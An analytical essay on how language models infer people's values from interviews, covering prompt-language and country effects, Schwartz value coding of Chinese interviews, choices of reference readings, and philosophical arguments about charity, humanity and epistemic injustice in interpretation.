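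When prompted in Chinese, the models put more weight on circumstances and less on personality than when prompted in English. Psychologists have found a similar difference between East Asians and North Americans. Asked about the father in English, a model might describe him as a devoted parent. In Chinese, it might instead mention that his city admits pupils by address, which leaves less of his behavior to be explained by his values.

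The language of the prompt also affected GPT's advice. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured an insurance slogan about "your family's future" when the researchers asked in Chinese, and one about "your future" when they asked in English. Lu and colleagues think these differences reflect cultural patterns in the training text. This is the obvious explanation, but they didn't test it directly because they only compared prompts.

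Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute Lu and colleagues' result. They tested eight newer models on more items, including 30 stories about behaviour instead of 12. Across all eight models, the language of the prompt had no significant effect on the explanations.

Sun and Wang's test is flawed, though, because they told the models, in both languages, to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had already found that a similar instruction makes a model's English answers similar to its Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang may have removed the difference they were looking for. Three of their eight models still showed a significant effect of language on this test, including the current versions of GPT and ERNIE.

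Hu and colleagues gave no such instruction when they asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 to rate ten possible reasons why an employee kept coming in late. English prompts produced more individual explanations and Chinese prompts more collective ones, which again matches the pattern among people. On other tasks, the pattern disappeared or reversed. For example, the models' descriptions of pictures focused more on the background in English than in Chinese, although among people this focus is more typical of East Asians.

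These studies suggest that the language of the prompt can change how some models, particularly GPT and ERNIE, explain behaviour. They don't support the broader idea that prompting a model in Chinese makes it culturally Chinese. A researcher with Chinese transcripts should therefore run the coding prompt in both languages and check how many labels change.

### Naming the country

Writing in a person's language and stating where that person lives can have opposite effects on a model's judgments. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave GPT-4o a description, in English or Chinese, of a person with possible symptoms of depression who lived in the United States or China. GPT-4o rated the depression 1.5 points higher when the text was in English, but 2.3 points higher when the person lived in China. Its score for recommending a therapist was also much higher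 when the text was in English (81 against 72), while the country made no significant difference to that score.

Naming the country changes the prior in Bayes' rule and usually makes a model's picture of the population more accurate. Tao and colleagues asked OpenAI's models ten questions from the World Values Survey, in English, first as an "average human being" and then as a person born and living in a particular country. They placed the answers on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression, and measured how far the answers were from the country's real position.

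Naming the country reduced the distance for 81.3% of 107 countries and territories with GPT-4-turbo, 77.6% with GPT-4 and 71.0% with GPT-4o. The average distance for GPT-4o fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but individual results varied enormously:

| GPT-4o's distance from | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

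GPT-4o's default answers happened to match those of Finns almost perfectly, but the match worsened when the prompt mentioned Finland. The model may have exaggerated whatever sets Finland apart in its training text, as a stereotype would, but the distances alone can't show whether it did.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, compared naming the country with switching the language. They put a different questionnaire, by Geert Hofstede, to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Six scores on a scale of roughly 0 to 100 summarise each country's culture. The table converts their totals into the average gap between a model's score and China's:

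| Prompt | Average gap from China, in points |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 37 |
| Chinese, no country named | 32 |
| Chinese, China named | 29 |
| English, China named | 26 |

Naming China in an English prompt worked best, even compared with naming it in Chinese. The corresponding gap from the United States was only 18 points when the prompts were in English and named no country. The exact gaps depend on constants that Luther and Brown chose to fit the scores onto the scale, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than the one between countries.

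Models may also understate the differences between nationalities. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, had six older models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from nine countries. Naming a country changed the models' answers, but the simulated nationalities differed much less from one another than the real ones do.

### When a true prior makes people look alike

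Even a perfectly accurate prior can distort the results of coding. If 100 fathers in the city bought flats near good schools, 70 out of Benevolence and 30 out of Security, the likelihoods from the first example imply that 14 of the Benevolence fathers (20%) and 9 of the Security fathers (30%) tell the story as our father does. A model with accurate estimates of these figures will correctly infer that Benevolence is the better guess for anyone who talks like this.

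If the model has to give one label, it will label all 23 fathers Benevolence. This is right for 14 and wrong for 9, the best score anyone could achieve from those words. But a report based on these labels will attribute Benevolence to every father and leave out the nine who were worried about their savings. Researchers can avoid this by asking for probabilities and adding them up. If the model gives each of the 23 fathers a 0.39 probability of Security, the total is about nine, which matches the actual number.

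Wu and Piper's study of story morals shows a similar preference for common values in a task that involves interpretation. They took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected three human-written morals for every version, 588 in all. They then had models write morals as native speakers from the same countries would.

The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote were more similar to those of individual human readers than two readers' morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. Wu and Piper think the models write morals close to what people typically write but lose much of the variety in human responses.

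GPT-4o and Gemini then labelled the morals with Schwartz's ten values. Values that were already common, such as Security and Benevolence, were overrepresented in the models' morals compared with people's, while Power, Achievement and Hedonism were underrepresented. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the human morals, but to only 2.6% of the models'. Gemini assigned labels more readily, and its figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though both models' labels showed it in the same direction.

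One human reader of a Korean story wrote "Fate takes strange paths" and another wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote about selfless love and sacrifice. Fate isn't a value in Schwartz's sense, and belief in it would be as hard to place among his ten categories as the market trader's reliance on God. A model that turns such remarks into familiar values makes the categories look more complete than they are.

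These results call for caution because models did the labelling, and the researchers had replaced about 12% of the human morals for looking too much like a model's, which could exaggerate the contrast. Identifying a novel's moral is also a different task from inferring a living person's motives. Still, the surplus of Security resembles the one in the Chinese interviews. If the same tendency is present there, a father who bought the flat mainly to impress his colleagues would be especially likely to be mislabelled. Readers might not notice the error, because people in Wu and Piper's survey preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those written by people from their own language group.

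Vicario and colleagues found that a model can also shrink the differences between countries, though not on every subject. They asked GPT-4o-mini, in each country's own languages, how justifiable various acts are, then compared how far apart countries were in its answers and in survey data. WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

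The model condemned bribery and tax cheating almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people do. Its answers on abortion, divorce and similar subjects clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than people's do. Because these are the model's own judgements rather than its beliefs about each population, they are evidence about projection more than about priors. They also suggest that bias on one subject poorly predicts bias on another, so a test on interviews about religion wouldn't show how a model reads interviews about money.

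### Did Chinese training help Qwen3?

Qwen3, which came closest to the experts on the Chinese interviews, was developed by Alibaba, a Chinese company. Chinese training data may have helped it understand Chinese speakers, but the developer's nationality is not enough to show this.

But Kostina and colleagues gave all four models English translations, so Qwen3 never saw the original Chinese, and a better command of the language could not have helped it directly. Knowledge of Chinese life could still have helped, such as knowing what parents there will give up for a school place. Kim and Baek's results suggest that models may be able to carry such knowledge from one language to another, so the translation weakens the inference but doesn't rule it out.

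The models differed in many other ways. Llama 3.3 has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3, but the researchers had to compress it more heavily to run it, which can reduce accuracy. Qwen3 scored 4.5 points higher than Llama 3.3, a difference of fewer than two of the 36 labels in the reference reading. Like the other models, Qwen3 assigned Security too often, so there is no sign that Chinese training corrected that error.

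The model from the other Chinese company, DeepSeek, did worst of all. This is weak evidence against the value of Chinese training, because DeepSeek built that distilled model from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama. The model was also the smallest and most heavily compressed of the four. Its result does show that a developer's nationality doesn't reliably indicate what a model learned from.

Studies of full-sized Chinese models have found similar results. In Luther and Brown's tests, both DeepSeek models gave answers closer to American survey results than to Chinese ones under every prompt, even when the prompt was in Chinese and named China. Hu and colleagues found that a model's country of origin didn't reliably predict which cultural pattern it followed, and Sun and Wang found no overall difference between Chinese and Western models. None of these tests involved reading interviews, so Qwen3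 could still be an exception.

Researchers could test this simply by giving the same four models interviews from Germany, also translated into English. If Qwen3 led by as much on the German interviews, it would probably just be better at interpreting interviews in general. If it led only on the Chinese interviews, its training data would be a more likely cause. Researchers could then take two copies of one model, train one further on Chinese text and the other on the same amount of English text, and compare their labels. They would need far more than 12 interviews to detect a difference of this size.

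## Who decides which reading is correct

A model's label counts as an error only against a reference reading, and researchers can get one from at least four places. In the case of the father who bought the flat, all four might give different answers:

| Source | Its answer | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | Achievement | Whether the label fits Schwartz's definition | What such a purchase means in his city |
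| Coders from his city | Benevolence | How people around him would understand the story | Whether he thinks as they do |
| His own questionnaire | Personal security ranks highest | How he ranks the values against each other | Which of them moved him to buy this flat |
| His verdict on a reading | "Benevolence? Yes, that's me" | Whether he recognises himself in it | Whether he would have accepted another reading just as readily |

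These answers don't necessarily conflict, since he may put safety first in life and still have bought this flat for his child's sake. But a model that labels the purchase Benevolence would be correct according to his neighbours and not according to his questionnaire, so a researcher has to decide what the label should describe before choosing a reference.

### Experts and neighbours

Experts know the definitions, so they will remember, for example, that achievement means personal success, while a neighbour might not. But they may share habits of interpretation that nobody on the panel notices, and high agreement among them can't reveal this.

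Coders from the speaker's community should know more than outsiders about what a school place costs and what in-laws expect, but there is little evidence that they read people much better. The closest test concerns emotions rather than values. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

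Against the authors' own labels, the similar strangers had an F1 of 0.32 and the dissimilar ones 0.28, a small but statistically significant difference. Five language models did better than both groups, at 0.40. When the models named an emotion, they were right about as often as the similar strangers, but they found half of the emotions the authors had reported, compared with 29% for the similar strangers.

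Nationality may be an even weaker guide. Wu and Piper compared the morals that people drew from the same story and found that those from two readers in the same country and language group were barely more alike than those from two readers in different groups (similarity of about 0.43 against 0.42, p = 0.054). The measure is rough, but a researcher who wants local knowledge should probably choose coders who know the father's school district, rather than rely on Chinese nationality alone.

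Neighbours can also be too generous. They may assume that someone so similar shares their motives, and a parent who made the same purchase has a reason to say it was done out of love.

### A month of chats and 57 questions

*AI and My Values* (January 2026) compared a model's reading with the two references that come from the speaker. Its 20 participants, eleven men and nine women, were aged 20 to 29, with a mean age of 23. They reported 15 cultural identities, including Mongolian, Korean and Danish, and lived in North America, Europe and Asia. But the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks and required good English, and most participants were students or young professionals. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may underrepresent people with traditional or security-oriented values.

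Each participant chatted with "Day", an AI companion based on Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it 159 messages on average over about three and a half weeks. Day's instructions were to behave like a good friend and didn't mention values. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used the chats to predict how the participant would answer the 57 items in Schwartz's questionnaire. For each item it gave a score from 1 to 6, a confidence rating and the evidence it had relied on.

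The model's score matched the participant's exactly for 30.1% of answers and was within one point for 63.6%. Two sets of random scores would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time, so the model did better than guessing, but by less than a reader might assume from the 63.6% alone. The results for individual values are more informative. The last column shows weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level) that penalises large misses more than small ones.

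| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Security–personal | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security–societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For independent thought, three-quarters of the model's scores were within one point, yet its kappa was almost zero. This can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a model that gives everyone a high score will usually be close even if it can't tell who cares about the value more. Part of the 63.6% may therefore reflect how alike these 20 young people were.

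The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. The researchers suspect that it inherited this from its training data.

In one such error, a Chinese doctoral student rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his 70 messages to Day, the fewest anyone sent. The model treated his silence as indifference, which the study of relationship profiles designed its "no data" option to prevent.

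The model did match an American history graduate's score of 5, although he had never explicitly discussed national security either. It inferred the score from his interest in strategy games and his reading about the risks of AI. Across the whole group, though, agreement on societal security was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.08).

Limited evidence also caused problems. One participant rated being wealthy 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

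### Recognising oneself

In the blind comparison of value charts, 15 of the 20 participants (75%) preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire answers, and five preferred the model's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 4% of the time.

The minority who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One participant realised that she had misread the questions about leadership. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she would answer more decisively next time, as the model had. A third thought the model did best on the items where he had reacted with "it depends". Even participants who preferred their own chart found some items awkward. A student of Korean literature hesitated over "secure and stable" because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

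So questionnaire answers include slips, habits and reactions to single words, and a model's different score may occasionally be right. But the speaker's verdict also has a weakness, because a good explanation can change it. After the blind comparison, participants could read the model's reasons for all 57 scores. When the doctoral student read that he didn't really think about his country's stability, he said it was true. He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent wording may have led him to give up an opinion he actually held.

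Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This may reflect how persuasive the explanations were as much as how accurate they were.

Another part of the study suggests that people fairly easily accept answers that only loosely resemble their own views. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how much AI-written answers to questions about wealth, community and their own lives sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged about 4.9 and those based on their questionnaire scores about 4.6, but those based on random values still averaged about 3.6, slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctoral student gave a 6 both to an answer meant to sound like him and to one meant to express the opposite views, and said the two didn't contradict each other.

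A researcher will therefore learn less by asking the father whether "Benevolence" is right than by showing him two equally well-written readings, one for Benevolence and one for Security, and asking which is closer. The father shouldn't know which reading the model wrote.

### When coders disagree

The experts who coded the Chinese interviews often disagreed. Such disagreement can be noise, if a tired coder would choose a different label next week. It can be real ambiguity, if the father's story supports two labels and each coder would accept the other's. Or it can reflect different viewpoints, if some coders reliably see a value that others don't.

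The labelling disagreement on the Russian texts looks like noise. The two people who labelled each text chose the same value 62.4% of the time, and individually they matched the reference label 78% of the time. If their misses were independent, both would match the label on 0.78 × 0.78, or 61%, of the texts, and neither would match it on about 5%. Chetvergov and colleagues report almost exactly these figures. If ambiguous texts had caused most of the misses, both people would have missed the label on the same texts more often. One would expect this pattern because the selection procedure had removed most of the unclear texts.

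Differences of viewpoint matter more for social media posts. Epstein and colleagues asked each rater 25 extra questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study, then used the answers to predict how that rater would label other posts. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.33, compared with 0.29 for a model that made the same predictions for every rater. This gain suggests that disagreement is not pure noise, because a person's answers about some posts helped predict their ratings of others. But the personalised model also learned from more posts, which may explain some of the gain.

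Majority voting hides this kind of difference. Suppose that two of six coders come from families that lost their savings, and both see Security in the same eight of 12 interviews. The other four never see it. If a label needs four votes, the reference reading will contain no Security labels. The vote would usually give the same result if those 16 labels were scattered at random among the six coders, so the researcher couldn't use it to tell a consistent minority from a few careless mistakes.

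A model that agreed with the minority would then look unreliable. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators, simulated this with a larger and a smaller group. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. The paper recommends testing the model against each viewpoint separately if researchers want it to represent both.

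Very low agreement causes the opposite problem. The test allows a model more error when people disagree more, and in the simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The paper advises against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

The Chinese interviews have a single agreement figure for all six experts, so readers can't tell whether the anthropologists identified different values from the investment specialists. Publishing each expert's labels and profession would let readers check.

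### The interview as a form of talk

All four references also depend on what people were willing to say, and to whom. Charles Briggs, a linguistic anthropologist, argued in *Learning How to Ask* (1986) that the interview is a culturally specific form of talk. Interviewers assume that a stranger may choose the topics, that a direct question deserves a direct answer, and that people can describe their lives on request. Briggs had worked in a Spanish-speaking community in New Mexico where young people were expected to learn from their elders by listening and watching, not by questioning them. An interviewer who ignores such rules may get short or evasive answers and mistake them for facts about the speaker.

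If Briggs is right, a person may hold a value that doesn't show up in the conversation. A father who thinks it boastful to talk about his love for his child might talk about property prices instead. Experts and models could then both wrongly infer that Security motivates him, because they read the same transcript.

The interviewer also decides which subjects to spend time on. Day's instructions allowed it to say when it was bored and to change the subject, so it might have moved on when a participant began to talk about national stability.

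People also consider what is safe to say. A Chinese interviewee may prefer not to criticise officials while being recorded, whereas praising stability carries little risk. An experienced anthropologist might discount such praise as a polite formula, while a model might take it literally.

Questionnaires have this problem too. In the large Chinese survey by Wang and colleagues, homeroom teachers gave out the forms and pupils completed them in class. One item concerns the importance of a strong state that can defend its citizens, and a 13-year-old might not want to give it a low rating with a teacher in the room. But the teacher's presence can't explain the whole result, because societal security also came first in most of the adult age groups, whose members answered online.

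### Too much Security, or too little?

The surplus of Security in the Chinese interviews is hard to judge because the references support different conclusions. Kostina and colleagues, who give no exact figure for the surplus, suggest that the models may be biased or may have noticed something the experts overlooked. Majority voting did not cause the surplus, because the researchers used the average of the individual experts' labels for this comparison.

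The models may have *over-read* Security, as models did when they mistook Conformity for it in the Russian texts. An earlier step in that study also suggests this. ValueLlama, the specialised model that first labelled the texts, chose Security more than any other value, for 24% of the 43,165 texts that a second model also labelled. The second model agreed with only 40% of those Security labels. However, many of the texts came from a collection on sensitive topics, so many may really have been about danger. The surplus of Security in model-written story morals is further evidence of over-reading. It appeared in stories from 14 countries, so it can't be due to anything specific to Chinese speakers.

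The interview questions could have made this error more likely, because they asked about people's anxieties and the problems their families faced. When a mother worries that her son will fail an exam, she wants him to succeed, but a model may choose Security because it responds to the worry.

The evidence isn't all on one side, since models assigned too few conservation values to the Russian texts overall.

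The panel may instead have identified Security too rarely. If the six experts cared little about safety themselves, they may have overlooked it in others, as some of Epstein and colleagues' raters seem to have done, but nobody measured the experts' values. Investment specialists might see saving for a bad year as ordinary prudence and not label it as Security, although they might equally be quick to notice it.

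The framework could also contribute, because security lay unusually close to universalism in Wang and colleagues' survey. An expert could have labelled a wish for a safe society as Universalism when the speaker was thinking mainly of safety.

That survey, in which societal security ranked first, doesn't show that the models were right. Most of the respondents were 20 or younger, whereas the interviews were about family life and money. More importantly, we can't tell from a national average what 12 people meant. Suppose Security is among the top three values of 70% of Chinese adults. In a random group of 12, anywhere from six to 11 people could easily hold it that highly, and we couldn't tell from the survey which ones. A model that gave everyone the label because they were Chinese would also match the survey, without using anything said in the interviews.

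The remaining explanation is that the survey and the interviews measure different things. Like the doctoral student, people may rate safety highly when a questionnaire mentions it but seldom bring it up themselves. This could explain why the experts found less Security than expected from the survey. It can't by itself explain why the models found more than the experts, since both worked from the same transcripts.

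The models and the experts answered different questions to some extent. The experts started from the 58 specific values, while most of the prompts had the models rank the ten broad ones directly. A model might have treated this as a question about the speaker's priorities in life and filled the gaps with assumptions about Chinese people.

Over-reading currently has the most direct support, because researchers have seen models make that mistake on other texts. The other two explanations rely more on guesses about the panel and the prompts. These checks could separate them:

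| Check | Models over-read | Panel under-read | They answered different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders from the interviewees' cities label the transcripts without seeing other labels | They agree with the panel | They agree with the models | They agree with the panel on what people expressed, and with the models on what people care about in life |
| Models choose from the 58 specific values, as the experts did | The surplus remains | The surplus remains | The surplus shrinks |
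| Judges who don't know the source examine the passages behind each extra Security label | The passages mention danger or rules, but no wish for safety | The passages express a wish for safety that the panel passed over | Few passages support the label, and the model relies on the speaker's background |

The second check would take almost no extra work, because the bottom-up prompt already worked this way. Kostina and colleagues would only need to report the surplus separately for each prompt. They could also give the 12 interviewees Schwartz's questionnaire and see whether the people the models labelled Security rank that value higher than the others do. With so few people, only a large difference would be visible, and if the models gave nearly everyone the label, hardly anyone would be left for comparison.

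## Whose framework should be used

Coders from the interviewees' cities could show which of Schwartz's ten values best fits each speaker, but not whether those ten were the right options. That depends on what the interpretation is for and on how people understand one another, which philosophers have long disputed.

### The case for common terms

The usual argument for coding every interview with Schwartz's values goes roughly like this:

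1. To compare people from different places, a researcher has to describe them in the same terms.
2. Psychologists have tested Schwartz's terms across cultures more thoroughly than those of rival lists.
3. So researchers should use Schwartz's terms.

The first premise is hard to deny. If one team labels Chinese fathers' motives "worry about school places" and another labels German fathers' motives "pride in a trade", nobody can tell from the labels which group cares more about its children's success. This is a reason to use a shared list, but the list doesn't have to be Schwartz's. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) also uses a common measure, but takes its statements from the World Values Survey. Shared statements can fit a speaker badly. In the paper's test, the remark that God is "moderately important" conflicted with both the statement that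 God is very important and the statement that God is irrelevant.

The second premise is probably true, but many researchers want a common list so they can compare countries' average scores, and those tests don't support that comparison.

A more basic objection is that many interviews aren't meant to compare people. A financial adviser who interviews the father about his flat wants to know what he will do next, not how he differs from a father in Hamburg.

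Defenders of a common list can reply that even a description of one person often involves a comparison. Saying that a father cares a great deal about his child's schooling means that he cares more than most parents do. This reply works for claims about how much someone cares, but not for claims about why he acted, since "he felt he owed it to his parents" is true or false of him regardless of what other fathers feel.

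Even a researcher who wants to compare people can code their answers in local terms before using the common list. For example, if 12 people in 40 interviews say they are repaying their parents and six others say they fear gossip, Schwartz's scheme would put all 18 under Conformity. A researcher who has the two local codes can work out that total later, but one who recorded only Conformity can't recover the separate counts. Coding locally first takes more work, because somebody has to develop the local codes and then decide where each one belongs in Schwartz's scheme, and coders could disagree about that too.

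### Reasons the father could recognise

The argument for local terms starts from the idea that we explain what someone did by giving their reasons for doing it. Something can only have been the father's reason for buying the flat if he could recognise it, at least on reflection, as counting in favour of buying it. An outside category may describe a pattern in his behaviour without identifying anything he could recognise in this way. So an explanation should use terms he could recognise, which will usually be those of the people he grew up with.

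Two cultures may use the same word for a value but mean different things by it. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 AI experts from ten countries about values such as privacy and fairness. The experts tended to describe privacy as belonging to a group rather than an individual, and fairness as equal access and representation rather than equal outcomes. However, the interviewers asked them to define each value "based on your cultural context", which encourages people to look for differences. The study also had only one to three experts per country, too few to separate a culture's view from an individual's.

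People can be wrong about their own motives, which is a problem for the argument. The father may sincerely say that he bought the flat for his child, although he started looking only after a colleague bought one. If an explanation of his motives needed his agreement, nobody could correct him.

But the argument requires only that he could recognise the reason, even if he wouldn't admit to it. If his wife says he did it to avoid losing face in front of his colleague, he knows what she means and may be annoyed because he suspects she is right. If a coder tells him that his motive was Power, defined partly as control over people, he may just be puzzled. Still, the requirement rules out very few explanations. Most people can recognise kindness, fear and ambition as reasons, so most of Schwartz's categories would meet it, at least when described in plain language.

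A harder problem is that "the culture's terms" may be the terms of its powerful members. Suppose a woman in Taipei visits her parents every Sunday, pays for their medicine and lives with another woman. She thinks of herself as a devoted daughter, but local coders who believe a devoted daughter marries a man and has children may decide that she doesn't value her duty to her parents. An outsider using Schwartz's list of values might do better, because they would at least label paying for the medicine as Benevolence.

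*Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan, suggests why such mistakes persist. Marginalised people may have no part in creating the shared terms for lives like theirs, may lack access to those terms, or may be unable to apply them where it matters. The study cites research on an online forum where bisexual people described how others misunderstood them because public discussion hardly mentioned bisexuality.

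The best reply is that a model should describe a speaker's motivations in the speaker's own terms instead of the culture's. This protects the woman in Taipei, but it weakens the case for any standard list of local values. The Chinese Value Survey, for example, includes chastity in women, which many Chinese women might not accept as a fair description of what they care about.

### Charity

The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that we can understand other people only by assuming that they are a lot like us. If they are right, a reader who uses none of their own beliefs and values to interpret the father can't interpret him at all.

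Quine's version of the principle of charity is a rule for translators. He held that if people seem to be saying something startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference in language, according to Lander University's notes on the principle. Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973–74) gives an everyday example. A ketch and a yawl are similar sailing boats that differ slightly in the position of one mast. A ketch sails past, and your friend admires the "yawl". Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but if the view was clear and your friend has good eyesight, your friend more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

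Davidson builds a general argument from such cases:

1. To know what people mean by their words, we have to know a lot about what they believe.
2. To know what they believe in any detail, we have to understand their words.
3. At the start, we know neither, so we have to assume one of them.
4. The only workable assumption is that they are right about most things, by our own lights.
5. So we can understand people only if we take them to agree with us about most things.

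He concludes that charity "is forced on us". It isn't a kindness that a reader may choose to withhold.

In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson extends this approach to values. We understand what people do by combining what they believe with what they want, and we can't work out either from their actions without knowing the other. He imagines a climber who wants a view of the next valley. The hard mountain certainly offers one, but the easy mountain may not. Suppose the climber values the hard climb exactly halfway between an easy climb with the view and an easy climb without it. If the climber chooses the easy mountain, we can infer that they think a view from it is more likely than not. This inference depends on already knowing how much the climber values each outcome.

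The same problem applies to the flat. Suppose a father buys if the following inequality holds:

how much he thinks the school improves his child's chances × how much his child's success matters to him > what he gives up

Suppose a father values what he gives up at 8, on the same scale as his concern for the child's success. If he thinks the school improves the chances of success by 50 percentage points, he buys even if he values success at only 20, since 0.5 × 20 = 10, which is more than 8. A father who thinks the school improves the chances by only five points also buys if he values success at 200, since 0.05 × 200 is also 10. Both fathers make the same purchase, although the second cares ten times as much. A model that misjudges what parents in the city believe about schools will therefore misjudge how much they care about their children's success, even with a perfect list of values.

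Charity also explains why the father's decision to put off dental work counts as evidence that the flat mattered to him. It is evidence only if toothache bothers him, which he never says. Readers assume it does by projecting their own dislike of toothache onto him, and the story makes little sense without that projection.

So projection can't always be an error. Davidson treats a first interpretation as a hypothesis that the interpreter may have to give up as more evidence comes in. A reader can reasonably begin by assuming that the father dislikes pain and loves his child, but is wrong to keep assuming that he would put his own health first, as the reader would, after he has described doing the opposite.

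### Humanity

A reader who applies charity crudely can choose the wrong label. Suppose the reader lives somewhere with good schools in every district and believes that a child's address hardly affects their education. If the reader assumes the father believes this too, his explanation about the school makes no sense, and the reader may decide he really bought the flat as an investment. The reader would then choose the label Security only because of their own belief about schools.

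Davidson's own version is less crude, because he allows for errors we can explain and for the effects of people's social conditioning. The philosopher Richard Grandy went further in 1973 with the *principle of humanity*. According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, we should assume that people's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality, and attribute to them what we would think and want in their circumstances. This means assuming that others reason as we do, but not that they reach the same conclusions. According to Lander University, the aim of charity is to maximise truth, while the aim of humanity is to maximise intelligibility.

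In the father's case, the reader should therefore ask what someone living in a city that admits pupils by address would believe. That person would think that a flat near the school helps the child, so the purchase makes sense without a hidden financial motive. The principle also covers beliefs the reader thinks are false. If everyone the father knows overrates the school, it is understandable that he does too, and his mistake is no reason to doubt that he acted for his child.

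The weak point is deciding what counts as his circumstances. If they include only his city's school rules and his income, readers still have to use their own values, and a reader who would never neglect their teeth for a school place may find him irrational. If they include his entire upbringing, "what I would want in his place" just means "what he wants", and the principle gives no guidance. In practice, a reader can assume he holds a few values that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding pain and looking after one's children, and use the interview to learn how he ranks them.

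The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Coherence means the father's attitudes should fit together sensibly, and correspondence means his beliefs should mostly match the world as the reader sees it. Neither principle requires the reader to assume that the father ranks values as the reader does, because he could satisfy both and still put family far above health.

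Davidson thinks it makes no sense to say either that some people's concepts are radically different from ours or that everyone shares one set of concepts, so he is not the ally that some defenders of universal values might take him for. He does accept that two languages can fail to match in particular places, and that we can describe the mismatch clearly because the rest translates well. Filial piety seems to be such a case, since English has no common word for it but a few sentences are enough to explain it to an English speaker.

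### Missing concepts as an injustice

Quine and Davidson treat a missing concept as a problem of understanding. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that it can also wrong the people whose experience it would have described. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), she distinguishes two forms of *epistemic injustice*, which harms people as knowers. In *testimonial injustice*, a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's example is sexual harassment at work in the 1960s, when others dismissed or misunderstood women's complaints because it did not yet have a name.

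Applied to value frameworks, the argument is that a list of categories determines which reasons a coder can record. If some groups had no say in the list, it may lack a category for reasons that matter to them, in which case reports based on it will misrepresent those groups to the companies and agencies reading the reports. This misrepresentation is unfair as well as inaccurate because it results from the groups' exclusion.

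The comparison with Fricker's example is imperfect. The women she describes had no word for what was happening to them, while a Chinese son has a word for what he owes his mother, but the coder's list leaves it out. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) classifies this kind of case separately as "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which powerful people choose not to learn perspectives that are available to them. This gap is easier to fix because a researcher can quickly add an existing concept to a codebook, while a society may need years to develop a missing one.

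Not every gap in a framework is an injustice. Schwartz's short questionnaire also seems to have no good place for wisdom, which many Germans value, but the reason isn't that Germans lacked influence in psychology. To show an injustice, a critic would have to link the missing category to the exclusion of the people who use it.

Researchers have applied Fricker's ideas to language models. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that hermeneutical injustice occurs when the training data in a language lack the words or concepts that a community needs. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali, counts it as testimonial injustice when a model gives lower scores to sentences that mention a particular gender, religion or nationality. This stretches the idea somewhat, because giving a sentence a low score isn't quite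 the same as disbelieving someone. A closer match would be a model that labels a refugee as having "no ambition" after she describes her plans for her daughter.

In the South African study *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave four chatbots the openings of two stories, one about a character getting out of bed and the other about a character collecting their school-leaving certificate. They used 12 different names for the main character, chosen to suggest people of different races and genders. The stories and the chatbots' answers to four questions about development came to 112 texts. Nompilo Tshuma, a character with the same name as one of the researchers, lived in a poor area and was motivated by her family's loving sacrifices. Schalk, whose name suggests an Afrikaner man, had a plan, a bursary and an engineering society to join.

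If models apply these expectations in interviews, they could infer that a Zulu speaker is motivated by family duty and that an Afrikaner who said the same thing is motivated by achievement. The study doesn't test this, because the chatbots invented people rather than interpreting them. It is also small, and McKenna and Tshuma present their findings as suggestive.

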